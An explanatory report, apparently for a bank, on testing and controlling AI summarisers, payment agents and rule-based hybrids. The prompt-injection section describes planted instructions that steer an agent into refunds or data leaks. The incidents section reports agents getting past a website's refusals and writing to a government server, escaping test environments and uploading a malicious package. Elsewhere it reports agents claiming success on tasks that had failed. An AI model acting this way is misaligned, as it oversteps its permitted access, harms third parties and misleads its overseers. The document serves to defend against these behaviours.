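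Because serious errors are rare, overall agreement is a poor measure of a grader. The bank needs to measure separately the share of bad summaries that the grader flags and the share of good ones that it flags by mistake.

To get them, clerks could label 100 bad summaries, some with planted errors, and 100 good ones. Suppose the grader flags 85 of the bad and 5 of the good. In a month with 10,000 summaries, 100 of them bad, it would flag 85 bad summaries and 495 good ones. Only about one flag in seven would be real, and 15 bad summaries would get through. The bank can correct for this:

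true error rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

Here the grader flags 5.8% of summaries, so the estimated error rate is (0.058 − 0.05) / (0.85 − 0.05), or 1%. But if the false alarm rate were 4% instead of 5%, the same flags would imply an error rate of 2.2%, and a test on 100 good summaries is too small to distinguish between those two false alarm rates. It's safer to use the grader to find suspect summaries and to have people estimate the error rate from a random sample.

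### Sample live output

Once version A is in use, clerks should regularly check a random sample of its summaries against the full files. If they check 300 and find no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be above zero, with a 95% upper bound of 1%. At a true rate of 1%, the chance of finding no serious errors in 300 summaries would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, and at any higher rate it would be smaller.

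For a clean random sample of n summaries, the bound is about 3/n. The table applies this to an example of 10,000 summaries a month.

| Summaries checked, no serious errors found | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Serious errors a month still compatible with the result |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | About 300 |
| 300 | 1% | About 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | About 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 10 |

The true number could be far lower than the bound, but a manager who reports "no errors in 300" should add that there could still be up to about 100 a month. If the clerks had found one serious error, the bound would have been about 1.6%.

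Better bounds quickly become expensive. At ten minutes per summary, 300 checks take 50 hours and 3,000 take 500.

### When the sample misleads

The calculation holds only if clerks catch every serious error in the sample. If they catch only 70%, the 300 checks are equivalent to about 210 perfect checks, and the bound rises to 1.4%, or about 140 errors a month.

A good overall result can also hide a group of customers the system serves badly. If 5% of customers write in a second language, a sample of 300 will include about 15 of their files. Finding no errors in those 15 summaries only shows that the error rate for this group is probably below 18%. Language is a realistic worry, since *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, Stanford HAI's audit of six chatbots, found a performance gap in Hindi and heavy reliance on English-language sources even for questions about non-English news. The bank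 should draw a separate sample for each group it's worried about.

The sample also covers only the period it came from. If the bank starts accepting photographs of handwritten letters in April, a clean sample from March doesn't show how well the model reads them. The supplier may also change the model. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos* (2026) reports that the 29 October version of GPT-6 Luna, the model in free ChatGPT, made more factual errors than the version from three weeks earlier on all six of OpenAI's measures.

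### Why published error rates are no substitute

A bank can't substitute a published error rate for this work. Recent figures vary too much, partly because they measure different things.

Fan and colleagues wrote 950 hard opening questions about law, research, medicine and programming, and had another model ask follow-up questions. They checked whether the cited sources supported the claims, except in programming. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) looked for fabricated references in academic writing. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) counted the nonexistent software packages named in about 40,000 answers from each model. *HalluWorld* (2026) asked about simulated worlds whose true state the testers knew.

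| Test | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Unsupported claims; for programming, answers with invented code elements | 30.2% for the best model with web search, 60.0% for the same model without |
| *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* | Fabricated references | 11.4% to 56.8% across ten models |
| *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* | Mentions of packages that don't exist | 3.6% to 5.0% across five models |
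| *HalluWorld* | Wrong answers about a simulated world | 5.0% to 8.1% for leading reasoning models |

Even within one test, the ranking can depend on the unit used to count errors. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate of invented packages per mention but the lowest per answer, mainly because it refused almost a third of the requests. A model can also score well on average and still do poorly on one type of question. In *HalluWorld*, GPT-5.5 was among the best models overall but got 25.3% of the questions about causes wrong.

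Web search helped much more with finding real sources than with reporting them correctly. On Fan and colleagues' research questions, search cut the best model's bad references from 38.6% to 7.0%, but the cited source still did not support 29.5% of the model's claims. Version A could likewise cite a real letter in the file but misreport what the customer wrote, and checking that the letter exists would not catch the error.

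Newer models probably do better on many of these tests, but progress is uneven. On OpenAI's factuality test, GPT-6 Sol made about half as many mistakes as its predecessor. In the package test, the best of the five 2026 models did no better than the best model of 2024, although the five did not include the strongest models of the time.

The software company Vectara runs the public test closest to version A. The test ranks models by how often their summaries contain invented content. The bank could use the ranking to choose which models to try, but the test doesn't include the bank's case files.

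### Invented content in a government report

In July 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a review it had commissioned from the consultancy Deloitte for about 440,000 Australian dollars. The review examined the computer system behind penalties for jobseekers. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited academic works that didn't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment. A corrected version published that October disclosed the use of a GPT-4o model, and Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee.

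Deloitte's staff and the department could both have looked up the references before publication. Looking up a title takes a minute or two, and checking a quotation against a published judgment isn't much harder. Such errors survive because people see no reason to check a reference that looks plausible.

Similar cases are common. Hetzscholdt counts sanctions in over 2,000 court cases. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Mehr Fake-Quellen in Fachartikeln* describes a study of half a million journal articles from January 2023 to March 2026. The study found more than 1,100 suspected fake references, and the rate was rising.

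### What only the developer can check

A bank can test a model's summaries thoroughly and still know little about the model. Only the developer has the full training data and can check whether it included pirated books, private medical records or questions from a benchmark the model later did well on.

The bank also can't test for dangerous capabilities itself. Finding out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon takes specialists and, ideally, a version of the model without its safeguards. Someone also has to do this before release, because a failure would harm people who have nothing to do with the bank. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's own safety document for the model, covers training data, attempts to bypass safeguards, hallucinations and dangerous capabilities, and includes tests by outside bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. The bank can read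 these results but can't repeat most of the tests.

| Question | Can the developer check it? | Can the bank check it? |
|---|---|---|
| What was in the training data? | Yes | Only from what the developer publishes |
| Could the model help someone build a weapon? | Yes, with specialists | No |
| How often does the model invent facts in general use? | Yes | Partly, with public tests |
| How often does it get the bank's case files wrong? | No | Yes |
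| Do the bank's clerks notice its errors? | No | Yes |

If the developer releases the parameters, the bank or a researcher can run many more tests, but the developer usually keeps the training data private. Even a good system card is weak evidence about the last two rows, because the developer has never seen the bank's files, instructions or clerks.

### What labels and watermarks show

The EU's transparency duty requires providers to make generated content detectable. They can mark it in three main ways, none of which tests whether the content is true.

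A visible label, such as "AI-generated summary", is the simplest. It works as long as nobody deletes it or copies the text without it.

Content credentials, a standard from an industry group called C2PA, attach a signed record to a file. The record lists who made the file, which tools they used and what edits followed. The signature shows who vouched for the record and whether anyone has changed it since. It doesn't show that a photograph depicts a real event, and a screenshot of the file normally doesn't include the record.

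A watermark is a hidden pattern in the content itself. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues described a method for text in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). Before each token, the software uses the previous token and a secret key to split the vocabulary at random into a "green" and a "red" part. It then raises the scores of the green tokens slightly, so the model picks them more often. Someone with the key can count the green tokens later. If half the vocabulary is green each time, the test is:

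z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

T is the number of tokens and G is the number of green ones. Unmarked text of 200 tokens should have about 100 green tokens. A text with 140 has a z of 5.7, which would happen by chance less than once in ten million texts. In a 20-token sentence, the same share of green tokens (14 of 20) would occur by chance about once in 17 sentences, so it is hard to tell whether a short text is marked.

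Factual text is also difficult to mark because one token often has nearly all the probability. When a model copies an account number from a file, for example, a small boost to the other tokens at each step doesn't change the output. Version A's summaries are short and full of such details. Paraphrasing the text also weakens the pattern.

A missing watermark doesn't prove that a person wrote something, because many models don't add one and a forger can choose a model that doesn't. Nor does a watermark prove deception, since a customer with a genuine complaint may have asked a chatbot to tidy up her letter. And in version A, the detector would give the same result whether the summary's theft date was right or wrong.

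## Checking an agent

A clerk can catch a wrong date in version A's summary before the bank acts on it, but version B's errors take effect before anyone reads them. Checking a sample of finished cases still shows how often the agent goes wrong, but it can't stop a particular refund.

Because an agent's own messages don't prove what it did, a tester has to compare the records before and after each case. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models this way on 507 business tasks, such as refunding part of an order or updating an insurance claim. Each attempt ran on a fresh copy of an invented company's databases and passed only if the right records had changed and no others had. In about 10% of failed attempts, on average across models, the main fault was a change that went through but left the records wrong, and in some of these attempts the agent reported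 success.

### How errors build up over many steps

A long task gives an agent many chances to fail. If each step succeeds with probability p, and errors are independent and never repaired, the chance that all n steps succeed is pⁿ. With a 99% chance of success at each step, an agent would complete a 50-step task without error about 61% of the time.

| Success per step | All of 3 steps | All of 10 steps | All of 50 steps |
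|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 97% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.7% | 99% | 95% |

A simple dispute at the payments desk takes about three steps. If the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, about 3% of these disputes would go wrong, or about 12 a day if the desk handles 400. To complete a 50-step task correctly 99% of the time, the agent could make only about one error in 5,000 steps.

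Real agents sometimes do better than this formula predicts and sometimes worse. They do better when they notice and correct their errors. If an agent corrected half its errors, its 50-step success rate would rise from 61% to 78%.

Agents also do better when errors cluster in a few difficult tasks. Suppose nine in ten tasks are easy, with a 99.9% success rate per step, and the tenth involves a badly scanned file, which lowers the rate to 90.9%. The average per step is still 99%, but about 86% of 50-step tasks now succeed. The tasks with bad scans nearly always fail and account for about 70% of all failures.

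Agents do worse when an early mistake makes later ones more likely, or when the work gets harder as the case file grows. If an agent's success rate fell from 99% per step in the first half of a 50-step task to 97% in the second half, it would complete the whole task only 36% of the time.

The evidence on whether agents recover from errors is mixed. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) injected faults such as tool timeouts and error messages with a probability of 20%, and most models did almost as well as they did without them. But Li and colleagues attributed 80% of failures, on average, to agents that didn't recover from tool errors, unmet preconditions or searches that found nothing. Some agents carried on as if a failed action had worked. Both results can be right, because retrying often fixes a timeout but won't fix a refund request rejected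 for a missing document.

### Success on every attempt

An average success rate also doesn't show whether the agent handles the same case the same way each time. Researchers measure this with pass^k, which runs each task k times and counts the tasks that succeed on every attempt. The similar-looking pass@k counts tasks that succeed at least once. That is useful for a programmer who can pick the best of five drafts, but not for version B, because each attempt would send a real refund.

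Li and colleagues ran each of their tasks 20 times:

| Model | Average success | Success on all 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have nearly the same average, but GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time on more than twice as many tasks. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89% of the tasks at least once but only 11% every time.

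These results also show that success depends heavily on the task. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on all 20 attempts at almost half the tasks. If it had a 66.5% chance on every task, independent of earlier attempts, it would do so on only about 0.03% of them. Consistent failure is easier to manage than random failure, because the bank can use tests to find which disputes the agent gets wrong and send those to a clerk.

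Other tests found similar gaps. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a test of coding agents, many models scored two to three times lower when all three attempts at a task had to succeed than when one success was enough. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) covers analytical tasks with several stages. In one category, 11 of the 13 agents tested did not get all three attempts right on any task, and the better of the other two did so on 11% of tasks.

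Many published scores don't show this. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that many papers give only average success, too often from a single run. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that even a perfect record proves less than it seems to. If version B handles one dispute correctly 20 times out of 20, its true failure rate on that dispute could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

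Newer models are improving more slowly in consistency than in accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and found only small gains in overall reliability. Many models were also sensitive to wording, so a customer who writes "end my plan" might get a different result from one who writes "cancel my subscription". In the customer service tasks, which are the same kind of work version B does, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. That finding is suggestive at best, because there were only 26 such tasks and a language model judged the violations.

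The bank could take 100 past disputes and run each one through the agent ten times, five times in the customer's words and five times reworded. It would then report how many disputes ended correctly all ten times. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting minimum results before the runs and not combining the measures into one score. The measures include how often the agent attempted a prohibited action, how often a control blocked it, and how long the system took to return to a safe state.

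The minimum should depend on what happens after the agent finishes. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. If a clerk had to approve each refund, the bank could accept more errors from version B, although a tired clerk would miss some.

### Instructions hidden in what the agent reads

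A language model receives the bank's instructions, the customer's complaint and the results of tool calls as one long text. It cannot reliably separate instructions from material it should only read. Someone can therefore change what the model does by planting a sentence in a complaint, an attached document or a web page, which is called prompt injection.

A planted sentence could produce a misleading summary in version A and a refund in version B. The attacker doesn't have to break into the bank's systems, because a complaints desk accepts text from anyone. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026 by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), warns that such attacks can also make an agent leak or alter the data it can reach.

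A good reliability score does not show that an agent will resist planted instructions, because Rabanser and colleagues tested ordinary variation and accidental faults but not attacks. Version B could handle a thousand honest complaints correctly and still follow an instruction planted in the next one.

Filters and better training stop some attacks, but the bank should still assume that one will eventually succeed and limit what the agent's account can do when it does. To test both the model and the limits, the bank's security staff can plant harmless instructions in invented case files and count how often the model requests a forbidden action and how often the payment software refuses it. A blocked request still counts as a failure by the model, even though the limit worked.

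### Mandate, identity and access

A written mandate comes first, because the other controls enforce it. It states what the agent is for, what it may do and who at the bank is responsible for it. For version B it could read: "The agent may read the case file and accounts of the customer who complained, refund a disputed charge of up to 200 euros to the account it came from, and write to that customer. It may do nothing else." The mandate should also specify how much the agent may decide for itself, since IMDA distinguishes the actions an agent can take from its freedom to choose among them.

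The mandate prevents the agent from gradually taking on new work that nobody decided to give it. When the mandate fails, the log contains tasks that nobody authorised, or two reviewers disagree about whether the agent was allowed to make a particular refund.

The agent also needs its own identity, meaning an account that no person or other program uses. Otherwise it might run under a clerk's account and inherit all the clerk's rights, and the bank couldn't block the agent without also blocking the clerk. Refunds made at 3 a.m. in the name of a clerk who works days are a clear sign that this control has failed. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) is planning a framework for agents in finance that will cover identity and delegated authority, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms*.

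That account should have only the access the job requires. Version B needs to read one customer's file at a time, so the software should open only that file when a case starts and close it when the case ends. The refund tool should accept a disputed charge and look up the destination account itself. An error or a planted instruction then can't send money to a stranger, because the tool has no field for an account number.

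An agent's access tends to grow because engineers add rights to solve a problem and rarely remove them. The bank can find excess rights by listing those the agent hasn't used in three months. A tester can also use the agent's account to request another customer's file. If the file opens, the control has failed.

This control is much harder to apply to an agent that works through an ordinary browser. As IMDA notes, such an agent can take any action a person could take with a computer and a browser, so its tool list is a poor guide to what it can access.

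### Limits and a separate test environment

Spending and rate limits reduce the damage from errors that the access rules allow. A daily cap limits how much the bank can lose in a day, and a rate limit gives people time to react. The runaway fault reached the 20,000-euro cap in 50 seconds. If the software also limited the agent to 60 refunds an hour, reaching the cap would take 100 minutes even with refunds of 200 euros each.

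A limit that never blocks anything may be too high, or engineers may never have switched it on. The bank can find out by sending requests above the limit to a test copy. In live use, a run of refunds just below 200 euros suggests that somebody has found the limit, or that the model is splitting larger refunds into smaller ones.

The agent should be tested in a separate environment with invented customers, no real money and no connection to live systems. Otherwise, a tester checking how the agent handles a hostile complaint could cause a real refund. Testers also have to reset the environment to the same starting point before each run, because a refund left over from one run would change the result of the next.

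To check the separation, an engineer can try to reach the live payment system and an outside website from the test environment. Both attempts should fail. The engineer should repeat the check before every test session, since one changed network setting can undo the separation. If the separation has failed, invented customers may turn up in live records, or the network log may show traffic leaving the test environment.

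### Record, stop and reversal

A record of every tool call lets the bank find the cause of an error and stop it from happening again, though it doesn't prevent the first error. Each entry should contain the time, the agent's identity, the text the model received, the call it requested, any rule that allowed or blocked the call, and the result. The agent's account must not have permission to change these entries.

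Each night the bank can match the record against the ledger. A refund in the ledger with no matching tool call means either that the record is incomplete or that something else is using the agent's access. A tool call marked as successful with no refund in the ledger means a customer may be waiting for money the bank never sent.

The bank also needs a way to stop the agent regardless of what the model does. An instruction to stop is only more text for the model to process, so it is safer to have the payment software refuse every request from the agent's account and cancel any refunds still in the queue. This prevents a fault from continuing while people look for its cause.

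The bank can't know whether a stop works until someone has used it. In a drill, a night-shift employee could trigger it without warning while the test copy is processing refunds. The bank would measure the time between the decision to stop and the last refund. The control has failed if refunds continue after the stop or if the person on duty doesn't have permission to use it.

Stopping the agent doesn't bring back money already sent, so the bank also needs a way to reverse the agent's actions. The simplest way is to have the payment software hold each refund for an hour before sending it, so that staff can cancel a bad batch without asking any customer for money back. Staff can't undo every effect, such as a message that a customer has already read. A drill with 100 mistaken refunds would show how many the bank can recover. If the number is low, the bank has been treating permanent actions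 as reversible.

The Mills Review, a July 2026 study of AI in UK retail finance, suggests more automation for routine, easily reversed tasks and stronger human control for high-value actions, according to the law firm Freshfields (2026).

### What was missing in three incidents

Several AI companies disclosed in 2026 that their agents had entered other organisations' systems. The incidents happened in developers' tests, not in bank products, but they show what happens when controls like these are missing.

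#### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered the systems behind a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had given it an ordinary research task about public spending on medicines, as part of an internal test. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, the website refused some of the agent's requests, and the agent got around the restrictions and wrote files to an internal server. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer".

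The agent viewed unpublished statistics and internal file names, but the government found no evidence that it had reached anyone's personal records. OpenAI said its models were looking up answers to questions about Australia and "took actions we did not intend", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*.

The technical details aren't public, so any diagnosis is partly inference. The agent needed access to public websites, so it couldn't have done the task without the internet. But it didn't need to write to anyone's server, so a limit outside the model could have allowed only ordinary page requests. The program could also have ended the task or alerted a person after the first few refusals.

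Monitoring was also missing, so the record could help explain the incident afterwards but couldn't help stop it. OpenAI found the activity on 11 August, 54 days after it happened, and told the Australian agency on 10 September by email to a public mailbox. It said it had spent the time in between validating and investigating the facts.

#### Test environments that weren't separate

ITPro reports that the July break-in at Hugging Face began when OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment, so the missing control was an environment that could contain them.

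*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the test environments to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and it judged the behaviour misaligned.

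Trying to reach an outside address before each test would probably have exposed the faulty connection. Saying that everything was simulated increased the risk, because it gave the model less reason to be careful but did nothing to block outside access. The same mistake could happen at the payments desk if engineers told version B's model it was using test money while the refund tool was connected to real accounts.

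### What regulators require and what they recommend

Few of these controls appear in law as specific requirements for agents. Singapore's framework is guidance that recommends limiting an agent's tools and access, managing its identity, requiring human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, testing before release and introducing the agent gradually. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* confirms that compliance is voluntary, though organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. A summary on Mondaq could mislead readers on this point because it refers to measures that organisations "must implement".

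IMDA revised the framework in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The new version lists controls and logging as parts of an agent, alongside the model and its tools. It also distinguishes limits built into the software from those written in the model's instructions. In October Singapore added a testing guide for agents and an accreditation scheme for firms that test AI, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026). The government is also considering stronger safeguards for high-risk uses, according to CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026).

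The UK's approach has more legal force but fewer specific instructions. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (24 November 2026) applies existing rules to agents. A regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance whether they build the agent or buy it. The FCA's central expectation, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms*, is that firms "demonstrate" that they understand their systems, how autonomous these are, the risks they create and the controls needed "in real time and in stress situations". Firms that break the underlying rules face fines, public censure or prosecution.

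A UK bank with a version B would therefore have to show that its controls work, but could largely choose which ones to use. A stop that staff have never tested would be poor evidence of control under stress. The bank would also need to meet the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to customers.

The FCA's examples of good and poor practice, published in October, have less force. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that they create no new regulatory expectations. They are still a useful description of common failings. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that some firms had deployed AI tools before deciding who was in charge of them, so staff had no clear way to raise a risk when one emerged.

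Incident reporting is changing from a recommendation to a requirement. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), the FCA has confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near-misses. For version B, a near-miss could be a batch of wrong refunds that the daily cap stopped. The bank could report it only if it had recorded what the cap blocked.

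US bank examiners mostly ask questions, such as whether the bank has a kill switch. The OCC's November framework guides those questions but adds no requirements.

| Document | What is binding | What it recommends or asks |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore's framework, January 2026 | Nothing in the framework, though existing law still applies | Limited access, managed identity, approval checkpoints, testing, gradual release and monitoring |
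| FCA's approach, November 2026 | Existing duties on the firm and its senior managers, including the Consumer Duty | Considering whether to accept payments that an agent instructs, and what liabilities would follow |
| OCC's framework, November 2026 | Nothing new, though existing banking law still applies | Evidence on permissions, reversibility, human authority to stop the agent and resistance to hostile inputs |

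A bank that operates in all three places could use Singapore's list to build its controls and the FCA's expectation to test them, which would be more than most banks do. In a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed agents, but Legal 500 reports that the agents mostly supported decisions that people made and carried out.

### What several agents add

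Suppose the bank splits version B into three agents. One reads the case file and extracts the facts, another decides what to do, and a third sends the refund. IMDA points out that this can improve control, because the bank can define each agent's tools and permissions separately. No single agent then needs access to both customers' letters and money.

But the agents now pass errors to each other. IMDA gives the example of an agent that invents an inventory figure, which leads other agents to order too much or too little. At the payments desk, if the reader misstates the facts in 2% of the 400 daily cases, the deciding agent receives eight wrong sets of facts a day. It can't find these errors if it sees only the reader's notes. If it also checks the original file and catches three-quarters of them, two a day remain. Another agent reading the same notes would add cost but very little safety.

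An agent can also gain access through delegation. The deciding agent has no right to send money, but if the paying agent carries out every request it receives, the deciding agent can in effect send any refund the paying agent can. An instruction planted in a letter could then pass from the reading agent through the notes to the paying agent, even though the paying agent did not receive the letter. To prevent this, the payment software has to check each request against the case and its limits, whichever agent sent it. A tester can send the paying agent a request with no open case and check whether the payment goes through.

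Responsibility also becomes less clear. If a different team runs each agent, each team's log may show that its own agent handled its input correctly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) recommends a record that follows a case from its source data to the final action, with one entry for each handoff between agents. The bank should also name one person responsible for the whole refund.

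Agents can interact badly even when each works as designed. In another of IMDA's examples, agents that manage machines and stock in a factory coordinate in ways nobody planned and create a bottleneck. The same could happen between companies. Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) quotes Ram Gopal of Warwick Business School, who sees the systemic risk in many agents acting together rather than in any single one. For example, if thousands of customers' agents moved savings in response to the same signal, a bank could lose deposits faster than its staff could respond.

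Some of the agents that version B deals with will belong to customers. The FCA expects firms to work out how they will know when they are dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent is allowed to do, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*. A customer's agent could file 50 disputes in a minute, then reword and resubmit each one that fails. The bank can't inspect that agent's mandate or switch the agent off, so it needs to limit how many disputes one customer can open and have a clerk look at the accounts that reach the limit.

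## Checking a system that combines rules and learning

A cap on version B's refunds turns the agent into a hybrid, and version C of the payments desk was one from the start. The checks for models and agents still apply to the learned components in both, but they don't cover how those components interact with the rules. Each part can pass its own tests and the system can still hold the wrong payments.

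### Four ways to combine rules and learning

In version C, a learned score feeds written rules. Rules can also screen a learned component's inputs, outputs or attempted actions. An input filter can remove account numbers from a complaint before the language model receives it. An output check can confirm that every date in version A's summary also appears in the case file. Version B's 200-euro limit screens actions.

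In another design, a language model translates a case into formal logic, and a program called a solver decides the case by working out what follows. Chalkidis and colleagues are working on a similar system for Danish students with disabilities who apply for extra grants, but with a rule engine instead of a solver. An applicant could easily miss the passage on page 14 of the 21-page official guideline about requests for more information, and ignoring such a request will probably lead to a refusal. The language model only handles the conversation, while the rule engine keeps track of which steps are done, allowed or due. Once a case manager asks for medical information, for example, the engine requires them to set a deadline.

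Finally, developers can build rules into training. Suppose the bank trains a model to read scanned invoices, on which the items must add up to the total. During training, the algorithm can add a penalty whenever the model's readings break this rule. One common penalty, called the semantic loss, is:

penalty = −log(probability that the model gives to readings that obey the rule)

The penalty is 0.11 if the model gives 90% of its probability to readings that add up, and 0.69 if it gives them 50%. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) points out that this rule is used only during training, so the model's later readings may break it. Other methods, such as DeepProbLog, keep the rule in place and give any answer that breaks it a probability of zero.

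### How researchers classify hybrids

Researchers call a hybrid neurosymbolic when its learned part is a neural network, the kind of model behind language models and image recognition. Henry Kautz, an American computer scientist, proposed six types in a 2020 lecture, based on how the two parts connect:

1. A network takes in symbols and puts out symbols, as language models do with words.
2. A symbolic program calls a network as a subroutine.
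3. A network passes symbols to a separate reasoning program.
4. A network learns from examples that a symbolic program produced.
5. Rules shape the network itself.
6. A network calls a reasoning program when it needs one.

*The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) instead uses four scales, which describe how explicit a system's reasoning is, what assurances it offers that it meets its requirements, how people and the system exchange knowledge, and how the system learns. The framework came out of a seminar at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. The assurance scale matters most for oversight, and ranges from components that need outside testing to designs that can't break the rule. The table applies both schemes to the four designs.

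| Design | Kautz's type | Assurance |
|---|---|---|
| A score feeds rules | 3 | The score needs outside testing |
| Rules screen a learned component | Closest to 2 | Software checks each output or action after the model produces it |
| A language model translates, a solver decides | 3, or 6 if the model chooses when to call the solver | The logic is correct by design, but the translation needs outside testing |
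| Rules built into training | 5 | Training encourages obedience without enforcing it |

Neither scheme is enough to plan a test. Kautz's third type includes both version C and the grants assistant, even though a bad fraud score and a misread letter need very different checks. Chiatti and colleagues describe their own treatment as only qualitative. But they report that systems in industry are learned modules joined by handwritten "glue code", with assurances as the hardest part, and a reviewer at a bank will probably find the same.

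### What hybrids do well

Supporters of hybrid systems argue that people can audit them. *A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides auditing into verification (proving that a system obeys a rule), traceability (reconstructing how it reached a decision) and correction (fixing an error without retraining).

One of their examples is a system that identifies birds. A network first labels features such as wing colour, and a simple classifier then uses them to pick the species. If the species is wrong because the network got the wing colour wrong, a reviewer can see the error, correct it and run the classifier again. A clerk could do the same with a system that listed the facts it had extracted from a complaint. A language model that goes straight from complaint to decision produces no such list, and any explanation it writes may not reflect how it reached the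 result.

Rules can also stop harmful actions. Guo and colleagues report that AgentSpec, a 2025 system that checks an agent's planned actions against written rules, prevented more than 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents and added only milliseconds of delay. When under attack, robots using RoboGuard, a similar system, carried out 2.5% of unsafe plans, down from 92% without it. In AlphaGeometry, a language model suggests steps for a geometry proof and a symbolic engine does the proving, so a bad suggestion wastes time but can't produce a false proof.

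None of the five families that Guo and colleagues rate scores high on verification, traceability and correction together. Pipelines like the bird classifier do well on traceability and correction but poorly on verification, because nobody can prove that the network will always name the features correctly. Solver-led systems like AlphaGeometry are easy to verify and trace but hard to correct, because improving the network's suggestions requires retraining it.

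Rules that screen actions stop only the actions their authors described. A rule against deleting customer files won't stop an agent from overwriting them with blank ones.

### A valid proof from a wrong fact

A rule layer guarantees only that its result follows from the symbols it receives. Suppose the bank has a rule to refund any unauthorised payment that the customer reports within 13 months. A customer writes that she lent her card to her son for groceries and that his friend later used it to buy a phone. The language model translates this as "authorised: yes". The solver then applies the rule correctly to that input and refuses the refund.

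AlphaGeometry mostly avoids this problem because its engine works on geometry problems already stated in exact terms, whereas someone has to interpret a complaint before an engine can work on it.

Small translation errors add up, as they do over an agent's steps. If a decision depends on five facts and each has an independent 98% chance of being right, all five will be right in only about 90% of cases, though the solver's logic will be valid in every case. Some errors won't matter. For example, a report date that is off by a day rarely changes the result. But the proof doesn't show which facts are wrong, so an auditor has to check all of the facts against the original letters before reading the proof.

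### Right answers from wrong concepts

A hybrid can get the final answer right while getting the facts wrong. Marconato and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut and illustrate it with a system that adds handwritten digits. A network names the digit in each of two images, and a written rule adds the two digits. The training data contains only the images and their correct totals, without labels for the individual digits.

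Suppose there are just two training examples. Images of a 4 and a 5 have the total 9, and images of a 3 and a 2 have the total 5. The network could learn either of these readings:

| Image | Correct reading | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 |

With the shortcut, the system computes 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5, so both totals are right. It fails only on a new pair, such as a 4 and a 2, for which it computes 3 + 4 and returns 7 instead of 6.

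Ten ordered pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so 60 readings fit the training data and 59 of them are wrong. More images of the same two pairs wouldn't change this, but new pairs would. Adding the example 5 + 5 = 10 to the training data forces the network to read the 5 correctly, and therefore the 4. Adding 5 + 3 = 8 then forces it to read the 3 and the 2 correctly. The full version of this task, with every combination of digits, has no shortcuts as long as the network reads each image separately.

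Marconato and colleagues also suggest training the network on products as well as sums. Four readings would still fit their two examples, because swapping the 4 and the 5 changes neither their sum nor their product, and the same is true of the 3 and the 2. Their conclusion that only the correct reading fits is therefore not quite right.

Shortcuts occur in practice. In an experiment from *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023), the training data amounted to four equations with five unknown digits, and several training methods often settled on a wrong solution. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) reports that concepts learned through a shortcut on addition failed when the task changed to multiplication.

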